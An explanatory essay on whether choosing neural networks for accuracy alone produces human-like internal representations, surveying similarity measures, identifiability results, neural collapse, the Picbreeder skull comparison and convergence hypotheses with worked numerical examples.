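# Whether selecting AI systems for accuracy alone would produce human-like internal representations

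## What is a human-like internal representation, and how can one be recognised?

Most current AI systems, including those that label photographs and those that write text, are built on artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples. An internal representation is the pattern of activity inside such a network that stands for an input, usually written as a list of numbers (a vector). Developers train and choose AI systems mainly for their test scores, and it is an open question whether this alone would lead a system to represent the world as people do. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call this area of study representational alignment. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems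 agree.

"Representation" has a more demanding meaning in philosophy than in engineering. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers use the word for any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Philosophers want to know what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Suppose a horse seen in poor light triggers the internal activity that dogs usually trigger. Correlation alone does not settle whether that activity represents dogs, or both dogs and badly lit horses. The engineering sense is enough for comparing a network with a person, but a close match in that sense does not establish what either of them represents.

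### From an input to a vector

A feedforward network, the simplest kind of neural network, is a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))). Each function is a layer that turns one vector into another. To compute each number in the new vector, the layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights.

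artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, describes a network for reading handwritten digits that is small enough to set out whole. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a vector of 784 brightness values. A single middle layer turns these into 512 numbers, and the output layer turns the 512 into ten probabilities, one for each digit. The 512 numbers are the network's internal representation of the image. Larger networks have many middle layers and therefore many representations of the same input, so a researcher who compares one with a person has to say which layer the comparison concerns.

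Training starts from random weights. A program runs a batch of examples through the network and compares the outputs with the correct answers using a training objective, or loss, which falls as the outputs improve. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss is seldom accuracy itself. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online deep learning textbook, explains that the share of wrong answers is hard to minimise directly, partly because it does not change smoothly with the weights, so developers commonly minimise a substitute measure instead.

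For the digit network, the substitute is log loss, which penalises a confident wrong answer far more than a hesitant one. Accuracy can improve while log loss gets worse. After five passes through the training images, the network labelled 97.0% of the test images correctly and had a test log loss of 0.68. Fifteen more passes raised its test accuracy to 97.7% but made its test log loss much worse.

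Accuracy is the share of answers a system gets right on a test, though here the term also covers any other score that depends on outputs alone. It matters most when developers choose between finished models. They hold back a set of examples from training, score each model on it, and keep the ones that do best. Neither training nor selection involves measuring the 512 numbers in the middle, and training changes them only insofar as the change improves the output. According to artint.info, even a network with two middle units can finish with quite different weights from one run to the next. Models can also produce the same outputs while working differently inside. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that return the same sorted list by different procedures.

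### Three senses of "human-like"

A network can resemble people in its representational geometry, meaning which inputs lie close together in its internal space and which lie far apart. If people think a dog is more like a cat than like a truck, the network's vector for the dog should be closer to its vector for the cat than to its vector for the truck. It does not matter which units carry the information or how many there are.

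A model can also resemble people in the evidence it uses to reach its answers. Hair and eyes occur together in photographs of faces, but *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey of comparison methods, notes that one model may use only the hair and another only the eyes. Their answers could agree on ordinary portraits but differ on photographs of people in hats.

Likeness of structure, the most demanding of the three, requires reusable parts for objects, causes and rules. Someone who understands what a wheel does can apply that knowledge to a truck, a wheelbarrow or an unfamiliar machine. A network might group vehicles as people do, and even rely on the wheels to do it, without having a separable "wheel" component that it could use in new combinations.

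*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose representations partly match people's in geometry but rely on different evidence. The study began with 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person looked at three pictures and picked the one least like the others. The researchers then simulated 20 million such judgements from VGG-16, an image classifier that neuroscientists often use. They used each set of choices to describe every object along dimensions such as "food-related" or "round", with 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The resulting geometries correlated at 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match.

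Most of the human dimensions were semantic, meaning they concerned what a thing is, while the network's were more often visual or a mixture of visual and semantic. On one animal-related dimension, the network had high values for cages and mesh but very low values for some animals. Mahner and colleagues also deleted dimensions one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed the predicted choice. In a sizeable fraction of cases, the person and the network chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions.

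The visual–semantic split is somewhat uncertain because it depends on ratings by two experts, who agreed about 82% of the time, though a separate check using text descriptions gave a similar pattern. VGG-16 is also an old network, and Mahner and colleagues found a weaker visual bias in CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

A world model is internal information from which a system can predict how its environment changes, including in response to actions. It need not resemble anything in people. A weather simulation can forecast a storm by moving temperature, pressure and wind forward in time over a grid of cells, without any component that stands for the storm as a single thing, which is how most people would think of it. A photograph classifier could also arrange animals and vehicles just as people do, yet contain no information about what any of them will do next. Finding a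 world model in a system would therefore not show whether the system has any of the three likenesses to people.

### Three ways of comparing a model with people

The odd-one-out method uses only people's choices, which has the advantage that nobody has to put a number on how alike two things are. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) applied it to a wide range of vision models, using 1.46 million choices that Hebart and colleagues had gathered from 5,301 online workers.

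To obtain a network's counterpart of a human choice, the researchers compute the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors. This is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out.

Suppose the vectors are dog (4, 3, 0), cat (3, 4, 0) and truck (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5 (for dog, √(16 + 9) = 5), so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by 5 × 5 = 25.

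| Pair | Sum of products | Cosine similarity | Distance (1 − cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| cat, truck | 0 + 12 + 0 = 12 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| dog, truck | 0 + 9 + 0 = 9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The dog and the cat are the closest pair, so the truck is the odd one out. If a person also picked the truck, the triplet counts as a match. Swapping the vectors for the cat and the truck would make the cat the odd one out, and the triplet would probably count as a miss. Such a swap might happen if the dog and the truck both stood on grass in the photographs and the network's features mostly tracked background. A network's score is the share of triplets that match, and guessing would give one third.

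Muttenthaler and colleagues also use a graded version, in which the probability that a pair belongs together is e raised to the power of its similarity, divided by the sum of that quantity over the three pairs. For the vectors in the table, this gives 46% for dog and cat, 29% for cat and truck, and 25% for dog and truck. With the graded version, researchers can fit a linear reweighting of the network's features to human choices, then score the result on pictures left out of the fitting. A good score after reweighting is a weaker finding than a good score without it, because the network contains the information people use but may weight it differently than they do.

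Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares tables of distances, such as the last column above, which covers three pictures. A researcher builds a second table for the same pictures from human judgements or brain recordings, and correlates the two, often by rank. If a person's distances for the three pairs, in the order of the table, were 1, 8 and 9, their ranking would match the network's and the rank correlation would be 1. If the person instead thought the truck slightly closer to the dog than to the cat (1, 9, 8), the correlation would drop to 0.5, even though the truck is the odd one out either way. Real tables are much larger. In one dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues use, 20 people arranged 118 photographs on a screen, placing similar ones closer together, which gives distances for 6,903 pairs.

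Distances are useful because the parts of a brain and a network do not correspond one to one. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares networks with human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaque monkeys, and human similarity judgements. A scan gives values for voxels (small blocks of tissue), an electrode records the activity of nearby cells, and a network gives the values of its units, but researchers can calculate a distance between the same two pictures from each of them. RSA also needs no fitting to the biological data. However, a high correlation does not show which features produced it. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that systems relying on different features can have highly correlated geometries.

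Linear regression, unlike RSA, predicts the recordings themselves (*DNNBrain*). For each voxel or electrode, researchers find the weighted sum of network features that best fits the brain's responses to some of the stimuli, then test its predictions on the others. The share of variation in the recordings that the features predict is called the network's neural predictivity. Early studies drew attention because networks trained only to sort images into categories explained a substantial fraction of the variance in high-level visual areas, more than the classic models of those areas did (*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*). But the fitting can enlarge some features and ignore others, so a network can have high predictivity even if its geometry is quite unlike the brain's.

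All three methods mainly measure geometry or what information a network contains. To find out what evidence an answer depends on, researchers have to alter the input or, as Mahner and colleagues did, remove features. To study structure, they need to test the network on new combinations of familiar parts.

### The ceiling set by agreement between people

People differ, so no model can match all of them. Asked for the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, most people would pick the candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious answer. If 15 people out of 25 choose the table, a model with one fixed answer can agree with at most 60% of them. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated from these that the highest attainable score was 67.22%, plus or minus about one percentage point. A network that scores 50% is roughly halfway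 from guessing to that ceiling. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a statistical model, fitted directly to the human choices, that reaches about 64%, so a model can come close to the ceiling in practice.

Brain recordings add measurement noise to the differences between people. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) estimates upper and lower bounds on the ceiling for RSA by correlating each participant's table of distances with the group average. The upper bound includes that participant in the average, and the lower bound leaves them out. When the same person sees a stimulus several times, researchers can estimate the noise from the variation in that person's responses. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) had no such repeats, so it estimated a ceiling for each brain area from the variation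 across participants and divided the model's score by it. Without this kind of correction, a model can seem to fit one brain area better than another only because the first area's signal is less noisy. However, a ceiling estimated across participants doesn't separate noise from real differences in how people represent things.

Some of those differences are cultural. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues describes a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages. Number and kinship terms matched most closely, and natural kinds and common actions matched much less closely. "Human-like" therefore covers a range, and the realistic target is for a network to resemble people about as much as they resemble one another.

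Researchers can test whether selection for accuracy alone makes representations more human-like by studying a series of increasingly accurate models, none of them trained or chosen for its likeness to people. They can check whether likeness in geometry, evidence or structure rises with accuracy. For geometry, they can compare the models' geometry with the human one, relative to the ceiling. For evidence, they can change or remove properties of the inputs and check whether the models' answers and people's answers change together. For structure, they can test familiar parts and rules in combinations that are new to the models.

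## Can two systems give the same answers and work differently inside?

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have different internal representations. Suppose a network with two hidden units scores pictures for whether they show an animal. The hidden units produce the vectors (1, 3) for a dog, (1, 1) for a cat and (1, 0) for a truck. The output is −3 times the first number plus 6 times the second, and any score above zero counts as "animal". The dog scores 15, the cat 3 and the truck −3.

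Swapping the two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the dog's vector to (3, 1) but leaves its score at 6 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 15. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, use this kind of swap to explain why nobody can work out a network's weights from its outputs alone. The swap doesn't affect comparisons with people, because every distance and cosine similarity stays the same.

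Scaling up a unit changes the internal representation more. Tripling the weights and constant leading into the first unit triples its value, and changing its outgoing weight from −3 to −1 keeps the output the same.

| | Original network | Stretched network |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for dog, cat, truck | (1, 3), (1, 1), (1, 0) | (3, 3), (3, 1), (3, 0) |
| Scores for dog, cat, truck | 15, 3, −3 | 15, 3, −3 |
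| Cosine similarity, dog and cat | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Cosine similarity, cat and truck | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity, dog and truck | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Odd one out | truck | dog |

The stretched network gives every picture the same score as the original does, but it would now disagree with most people about the odd one out.

In the general case, suppose a hidden vector h comes straight from a weighted sum, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix A, a network with Ah in place of h and WA⁻¹ in place of W has the same outputs, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. Rotations preserve the geometry of the hidden vectors, but most other matrices change it. RSA would detect that change, but ordinary linear regression onto brain recordings would not, because the regression can undo A. The two networks can therefore score the same on one measure of human-likeness and differently on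 another.

Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must be alike in one of the three ways, the evidence their answers depend on, because any change to a picture would affect both networks' answers in the same way. Equal test scores establish much less, as the earlier example of hair and eyes in portraits showed.

### How much equal outputs fix

A statistical model is identifiable if its outputs determine its inner workings. Neural networks fail this test as far as individual weights are concerned, but Roeder and colleagues proved that a large family of them passes a weaker version. In this family, the model turns an input x into a vector f(x) and each possible answer y into a vector g(y). The probability of an answer is

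p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Ordinary image classifiers belong to the family. So do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which x is the text so far and y is the next token (a word or part of one).

The proof is short. For two answers a and b, divide p(a | x) by p(b | x). The sums cancel, and the logarithm of what remains is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). If a second model gives exactly the same probabilities, its own vectors f′ and g′ must satisfy

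(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

If f(x) has M components, M suitable pairs of answers give M equations, and solving them gives f′(x) = Af(x), where the matrix A is the same for every input. Each representation is therefore a linear map of the other.

This works only if the differences between answer vectors point in M independent directions, which requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand numbers. The digit-reading network described earlier does not, because it has 512 hidden numbers and only ten answers.

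*Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of theory about language models, describes a related "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, if a concept corresponds to a direction in one model's internal space, it does so in every model with the same output distribution. But the stretch in the table is also a linear map, so the theorem doesn't settle whether distances and odd-one-out choices match. It also requires every probability to match on every input. Equal accuracy is a far weaker condition, since two classifiers that are both right 90% of the time may be wrong about different pictures.

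Separately trained models never give exactly the same outputs, so in practice it matters more whether nearly equal outputs imply similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between two models' outputs by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log ratio between their probabilities that is zero when the probabilities agree. They proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's representation into the other's.

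Their construction starts from a model in which every answer vector has the same length and each input's vector points most nearly towards its top answer. The second model shuffles the same vectors among the answers and moves each cluster of inputs along with its answer. Cat pictures still lie beside the "cat" vector and still get the answer "cat", but the neighbouring cluster might now be trucks instead of dogs. The models' outputs differ only in the probabilities of the lower-ranked answers. For a cat picture, the first model leaves a little probability for "dog", and the second leaves it for "truck". Lengthening the answer vectors shrinks these small probabilities towards zero without moving the input vectors. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities from 0.89 to 0.0001. A correlation that would equal 1 if a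 linear map connected the two representations never rose above about 0.001.

Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's final representation had only two numbers. In one run the truck cluster ended up between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and the correlation between their representations was 0.55. The experiment shows that networks can perform similarly with different internal geometry, but it is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. Two numbers leave little room to separate ten classes, and the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close.

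Nielsen and colleagues also found that closeness under a stricter measure does limit how different two representations can be. The measure compares log-probabilities, so even very unlikely answers count. The guarantee is loose, though, because for vectors of M numbers it sets no limit until the distance falls below 1/(2M), or 0.0005 when M is 1,000. These results concern a model's final representation, and extending them to earlier layers is an open problem. In a small artificial task, wider networks developed more similar representations, which fits the view that training tends to favour one solution.

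Accuracy is an especially poor guide to how a network works inside because it depends only on the network's top answer. When each picture has a single correct label, log loss depends only on the probability the network gives that label. Neither measure directly rewards a network for ranking "dog" second when the picture shows a cat.

### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured what happens to image classifiers when training continues long after they label essentially every training picture correctly. They used three kinds of network and seven datasets, with equal numbers of pictures in each class, and trained for 300 to 350 passes through the data. The final-layer vectors for pictures of the same class drew together around their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the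 average of all the vectors, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The final layer's weights lined up with the class means, so that the network assigned each picture to the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

The number of classes, K, determines the angle when the class means have length 1 and the same cosine c between any two. The means add up to zero because they are measured from their average. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and setting this to zero gives c = −1/(K − 1). With three classes, the cosine is −0.5, and the means form a triangle with 120° between them. ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so its cosine would be −1/999, or about −0.001. The angle would be 90.06°, and any two means would be 1.415 apart.

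"Dog" would then be as far from "cat" as from "truck". An odd-one-out test on the class means would end in a three-way tie, and the graded version would give each pair 33%, the same as guessing. Test accuracy also tended to improve during the collapse, so a developer who kept the most accurate version of such a network could end up with one whose class means had lost more of the human ordering of similarities.

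Real networks do not reach this limit, and the variation that remains is informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs and trained a network on the resulting five labels until its representations appeared to have collapsed. They then clustered the network's final-layer vectors without using any labels and recovered the original ten classes. The network had kept apart kinds of picture that its training labels did not distinguish. This result is about differences within a label, so it doesn't show that dogs ended up nearer to cats than to trucks. The surviving differences are also small, and a plain table of distances could easily miss them even if a fitted reweighting of the features revealed them.

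Neural collapse is mainly a result about classifiers with balanced classes. It does not apply directly to language models, where some next words are far more common than others and training error never reaches zero because the same text can continue in several ways.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Linear maps and equal angles reveal little about structural likeness, which requires reusable parts. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied this likeness in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* using two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

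The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 at a time, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered and recombined the networks that generated the chosen pictures, occasionally adding units or connections. Visitors could also start from pictures others had published. The site set no target, and people followed whatever looked interesting.

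Each network draws only one picture. Its inputs are a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and its outputs are that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input on the grid. A researcher can draw each hidden unit in the same way, by recording its value at every pixel. A language model has far too many possible inputs for a researcher to record a unit's value for all of them.

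To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the bred network as a conventional layered one that performs the same computation. They did this because gradient descent had got stuck in all three attempts on the original, irregular wiring. They then replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colours on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. The resulting image looks the same as the original skull.

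The pictures of the two networks' hidden units look nothing alike. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and it has separate units for the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and many of its units pass earlier patterns forward. The retrained network's units show irregular, finely detailed patches, and the two sides of the skull do not match until the output layer.

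Kumar and colleagues also changed single weights gradually and redrew the picture each time. One weight in the bred network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes it wink. In the retrained network, changing a weight distorts the skull without any recognisable pattern. The published examples are a selection, but the full set is public. The researchers repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side. In the retrained network, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

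They call the retrained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, as when separate computations draw the left and right halves of a symmetrical skull. "Entangled" means that features that should vary independently, such as the apple's size and its stem, affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity is represented once and independent features stay separate.

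Two formulas for the absolute value of x make the first distinction concrete:

- y = k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), with k = 1
- y = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x), with a = b = 1

The two systems give the same answer for every x. Doubling k makes both arms of the V steeper, while doubling a makes only the right arm steeper.

The skull result might arise because the retrained network is just as orderly but rotated, with its meaningful directions running across many units. To test this, Kumar and colleagues first redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its values vary most, and the pictures became only slightly tidier. They then changed weights along random directions, which favours no particular set of axes. The bred pictures still changed coherently, while the retrained ones still lost coherence. Random directions could miss a few special ones, so this does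 not rule out every hidden arrangement, but it makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation.

The choice of units might also matter, since the bred networks include sine waves and bell curves, and a bell curve is symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained networks made only of the standard units that replace negative numbers with zero. This time skull shapes appeared in the hidden units, but erratic fine patterns overlaid them and cancelled out at the output.

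These internal differences matter once training resumes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared hand-built networks for the absolute value of x with networks trained from scratch. They repeatedly trained both kinds towards a new slope and back again, using only positive values, and then measured the error on negative values. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and Picbreeder networks showed the same advantage over retrained copies. However, too large a jump in slope broke the hand-built arrangement too. Lehman and Stanley also point out that a tidy representation may not be the intended one. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value of x looks the same as one stretch of a repeating triangle wave, so a network could be unified and factored around the wrong regularity.

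### How far the skull result carries

People chose the bred network's ancestors, an advantage that has little to do with gradient descent. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's family tree, between steps 20 and 36, and survived because visitors kept picking the descendants of symmetric images. That a network shaped by human choices has parts people recognise is not very surprising. Kumar and colleagues put more weight on the absence of a fixed target. They cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, aimed directly at Picbreeder images, produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals.

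*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations, because AI models that process both images and text, rather than people, chose the pictures. When the weights of one of the resulting skull networks were varied, the picture changed fairly smoothly, and most versions still looked like skulls. The hidden units were less fractured than those of the retrained network, but they did not separate neatly into features such as a mouth or an eye. This suggests that search without a fixed target helps somewhat and that human choice may add more. However, this is only one skull, and the choices of models trained on human pictures and captions probably reflect some human taste.

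A network that draws only one picture also benefits little from reusing parts. If it had to draw a million different skulls, symmetry might be the most efficient way to do it. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and leave the experiment to future work. Their comparison also lacks a set of examples held back from training, which selection for accuracy normally includes. The retrained network learned from the whole picture, so there were no unseen pixels on which to compare it with the bred one.

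Testing on held-out examples, which a system did not see in training, can distinguish internally different systems that do equally well on the training examples. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, to divide whole numbers modulo 97. In one run, it learned the training problems in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands more and reached 99% only after about 79,000. By then its units had highly regular patterns, which had been faintly visible much earlier.

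The same study tested whether gradient descent can be steered towards more regular representations. Sheppard and colleagues added a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first one's internal activity, and they penalised the first network when that activity was hard to compress. The fastest version combined this penalty with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. It reached 99% on held-out problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone, comparing medians over eight runs. The compression penalty also made the hidden units of a butterfly-drawing network visibly more regular. But a compressible representation is not necessarily factored into separate parts for separate features. Kumar and colleagues had warned that the most compact description of a skull might have no separate part for winking.

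Whether a network's representations fracture also depends on its architecture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that ordinary gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts in small networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always produce fracture, but getting the right answers doesn't prevent it.

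The evidence for large models is much thinner. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model used separate procedures for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that the procedures had merged, or that there were still several and each now worked. Three trials are too few to tell which, and more might not help, because two systems organised quite differently can both be right every time, as the skull networks show. Sheppard and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work. Their study is also not an independent check on the original claim, because it shares two authors, Lehman and Stanley, with the 2025 study.

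## Why might accurate systems arrive at the same representation?

Training might tend to produce networks that work alike inside, even though networks can reach the same right answers in different ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that as AI models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and text are like the shadows, and the events that gave rise to them are the reality.

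### Three pressures towards convergence

A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can represent dogs and cats identically, but not if it also has to pick out animals that bark. Each added task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Extra training examples have the same effect. Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as a large set of tasks, which would make language models especially constrained.

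Model size is the second pressure. If one representation is best for a training objective, two small networks may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it. But a large network also has more ways of producing the same answers, so Huh and colleagues add a third pressure, a bias in training towards simple solutions. Some of this bias comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, and some seems to arise without them. Huh and colleagues suggest that the bias grows stronger as networks get bigger.

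The first argument depends on the third, because more tasks can't rule out recodings that leave the outputs unchanged, like the stretched hidden unit in the earlier example, but a preference for simplicity might. Under weight decay, for instance, only one scaling of each unit minimises the sum of the squared weights. The simplest solution may still not be the human one.

### When training does fix the geometry

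Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of contrastive learning, a common way of training networks without labels. The network receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments ("positive" pairs) and the rest from unrelated moments ("negative" pairs). It turns each observation into a vector and uses the dot product of a pair's two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) to estimate the log odds that the pair is positive.

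By Bayes' rule, the true odds are proportional to how often the two observations occur close together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The best possible learner's dot products therefore equal the PMI plus a constant. Suppose dogs, cats and trucks each appear at 20% of moments. Any two of them would then appear together by chance in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs.

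| Pair | Share of nearby pairs | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 8% | 2 | 0.69 |
| cat, truck | 2% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| dog, truck | 1% | 0.25 | −1.39 |

If the three vectors have equal length, the dog and cat vectors are closer to each other than either is to the truck vector. A second learner might read text in which exactly one word stands for each event. The word "dog" appears whenever a dog does, so every share in the table and every PMI stays the same. The learner that has seen only words therefore ends up with the same geometry as the one that has seen only pictures.

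This result is stronger than that of Roeder and colleagues, whose linear map could change distances. A contrastive learner's output is the dot product of its representations, so stretching a unit would alter the output and make it worse. The added constant doesn't affect distances because it cancels out in the calculation. But the result depends on a training objective that scores similarity directly, and a classifier selected for accuracy doesn't have that constraint.

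The proof also requires each observation to correspond to exactly one event, with no information lost. Real captions don't meet this condition. If writers mentioned dogs and trucks together in 4% of nearby pairs instead of 1%, the text learner's PMI for that pair would be 0 instead of −1.39.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and several others. Some information doesn't carry over between images and text, such as the full experience of watching a total solar eclipse or the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how far models trained on them can converge, and in a preliminary test they found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. They had not seen comparable convergence in robotics. They also expect that a system built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting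 protein structures, might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of reality.

One of their exceptions is that models could grow more alike, and more like people, because of what developers choose to build, even if other kinds of representation would be just as accurate. Researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware.

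### Hard tasks and minimal systems

The argument from many tasks has a counterpart in neuroscience, the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins set out in 2024. The principle is that, for a network of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions should be more alike. Cao and Yamins used this to explain why networks trained on difficult tasks predict brain recordings. Their version was informal and did not define exactly what makes a task hard or how to count its solutions.

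*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) defines a task's difficulty, for a given layer, as the smallest number of units, m, whose nonlinearity the layer must use to solve it. A standard unit's response has a kink at zero, and the unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of the kink and the next layer uses its output.

Suppose linear maps connect two networks both before and after such a step. These maps can't erase a kink, so each used unit in one network must have a counterpart in the other. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the share of matching units is at least m/d, where m is the number of units the task needs and d is the number of units in the first network's layer. If a task needed 400 units out of 512, at least 78% would match. They also give theorems in which a linear match at the final layer implies a match at the earlier ones.

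They conclude that convergent evolution between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for hard enough tasks, but the guarantee weakens as networks grow larger than the task requires. With 4,000 units instead of 512, the theorem would guarantee a match for only 10% of them on the same task. Selection for accuracy gives a developer no reason to keep a network minimal, which is also why the two skull-drawing networks don't contradict the theorem. Standard units also count as matching even if each one is rescaled, so the stretched network would match the original perfectly and still choose a different odd one out. The theorem does exclude rescaling for softplus units, which have a smooth curve in place of the kink.

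A corollary in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a convergence result for systems that act by comparing the internal memories of two agents. Each agent condenses its history of observations and actions into a memory state, then bets on whether a given sequence of actions would produce a given result. Its regret is the proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible rate.

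The corollary has four conditions:

- Both agents face the same family of tests.
- Their regret on those tests approaches zero.
- Whenever two histories call for different sets of confident bets, some test in the family has clearly opposite answers for them. "Clearly" means by a fixed margin, for example a probability of at least 60% for one history and at most 40% for the other.
- Each memory is minimal, so histories that call for the same confident bets on every test share one memory state.

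The two memories must then sort histories into exactly the same groups, and an invertible map connects them.

An invertible map preserves information but may change distances. For example, an agent might have to predict whether the thing in front of it will come when called and whether it will start when someone turns a key. The answers are yes and no for a dog, no and no for a cat, and no and yes for a truck, so a minimal memory needs three states. One agent might store the dog, the cat and the truck as 0, 1 and 10, and another might store them as 0, 10 and 1. Each code translates perfectly into the other, and both agents predict the answers equally well. But the dog is closer to the cat in the first code and closer to the truck in the second.

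A wolf would get the same two answers as the cat, so a minimal memory would not distinguish wolves from cats. People do distinguish them, and they make many other distinctions that no current task requires. The corollary would therefore apply to a person and a machine only if both faced the same tests and neither kept anything extra. Even then, it would show only that they drew the same distinctions. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must separate states its goals never test.

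### Counting shared neighbours

Since the theorems leave so much open, the case for convergence rests largely on measurements. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, a researcher lists the k inputs that lie closest to it in each network, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. The score is the average over all n inputs:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |Nᵢ ∩ N′ᵢ| / k

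where Nᵢ and N′ᵢ are the two lists for input i.

In both the original and stretched networks from the earlier example, with k = 1, the cat is the nearest neighbour of the dog and of the truck. The cat's own nearest neighbour is the dog in the original network and the truck in the stretched one. Two of the three lists match, so the overlap is 0.67, even though the odd one out differs between the networks.

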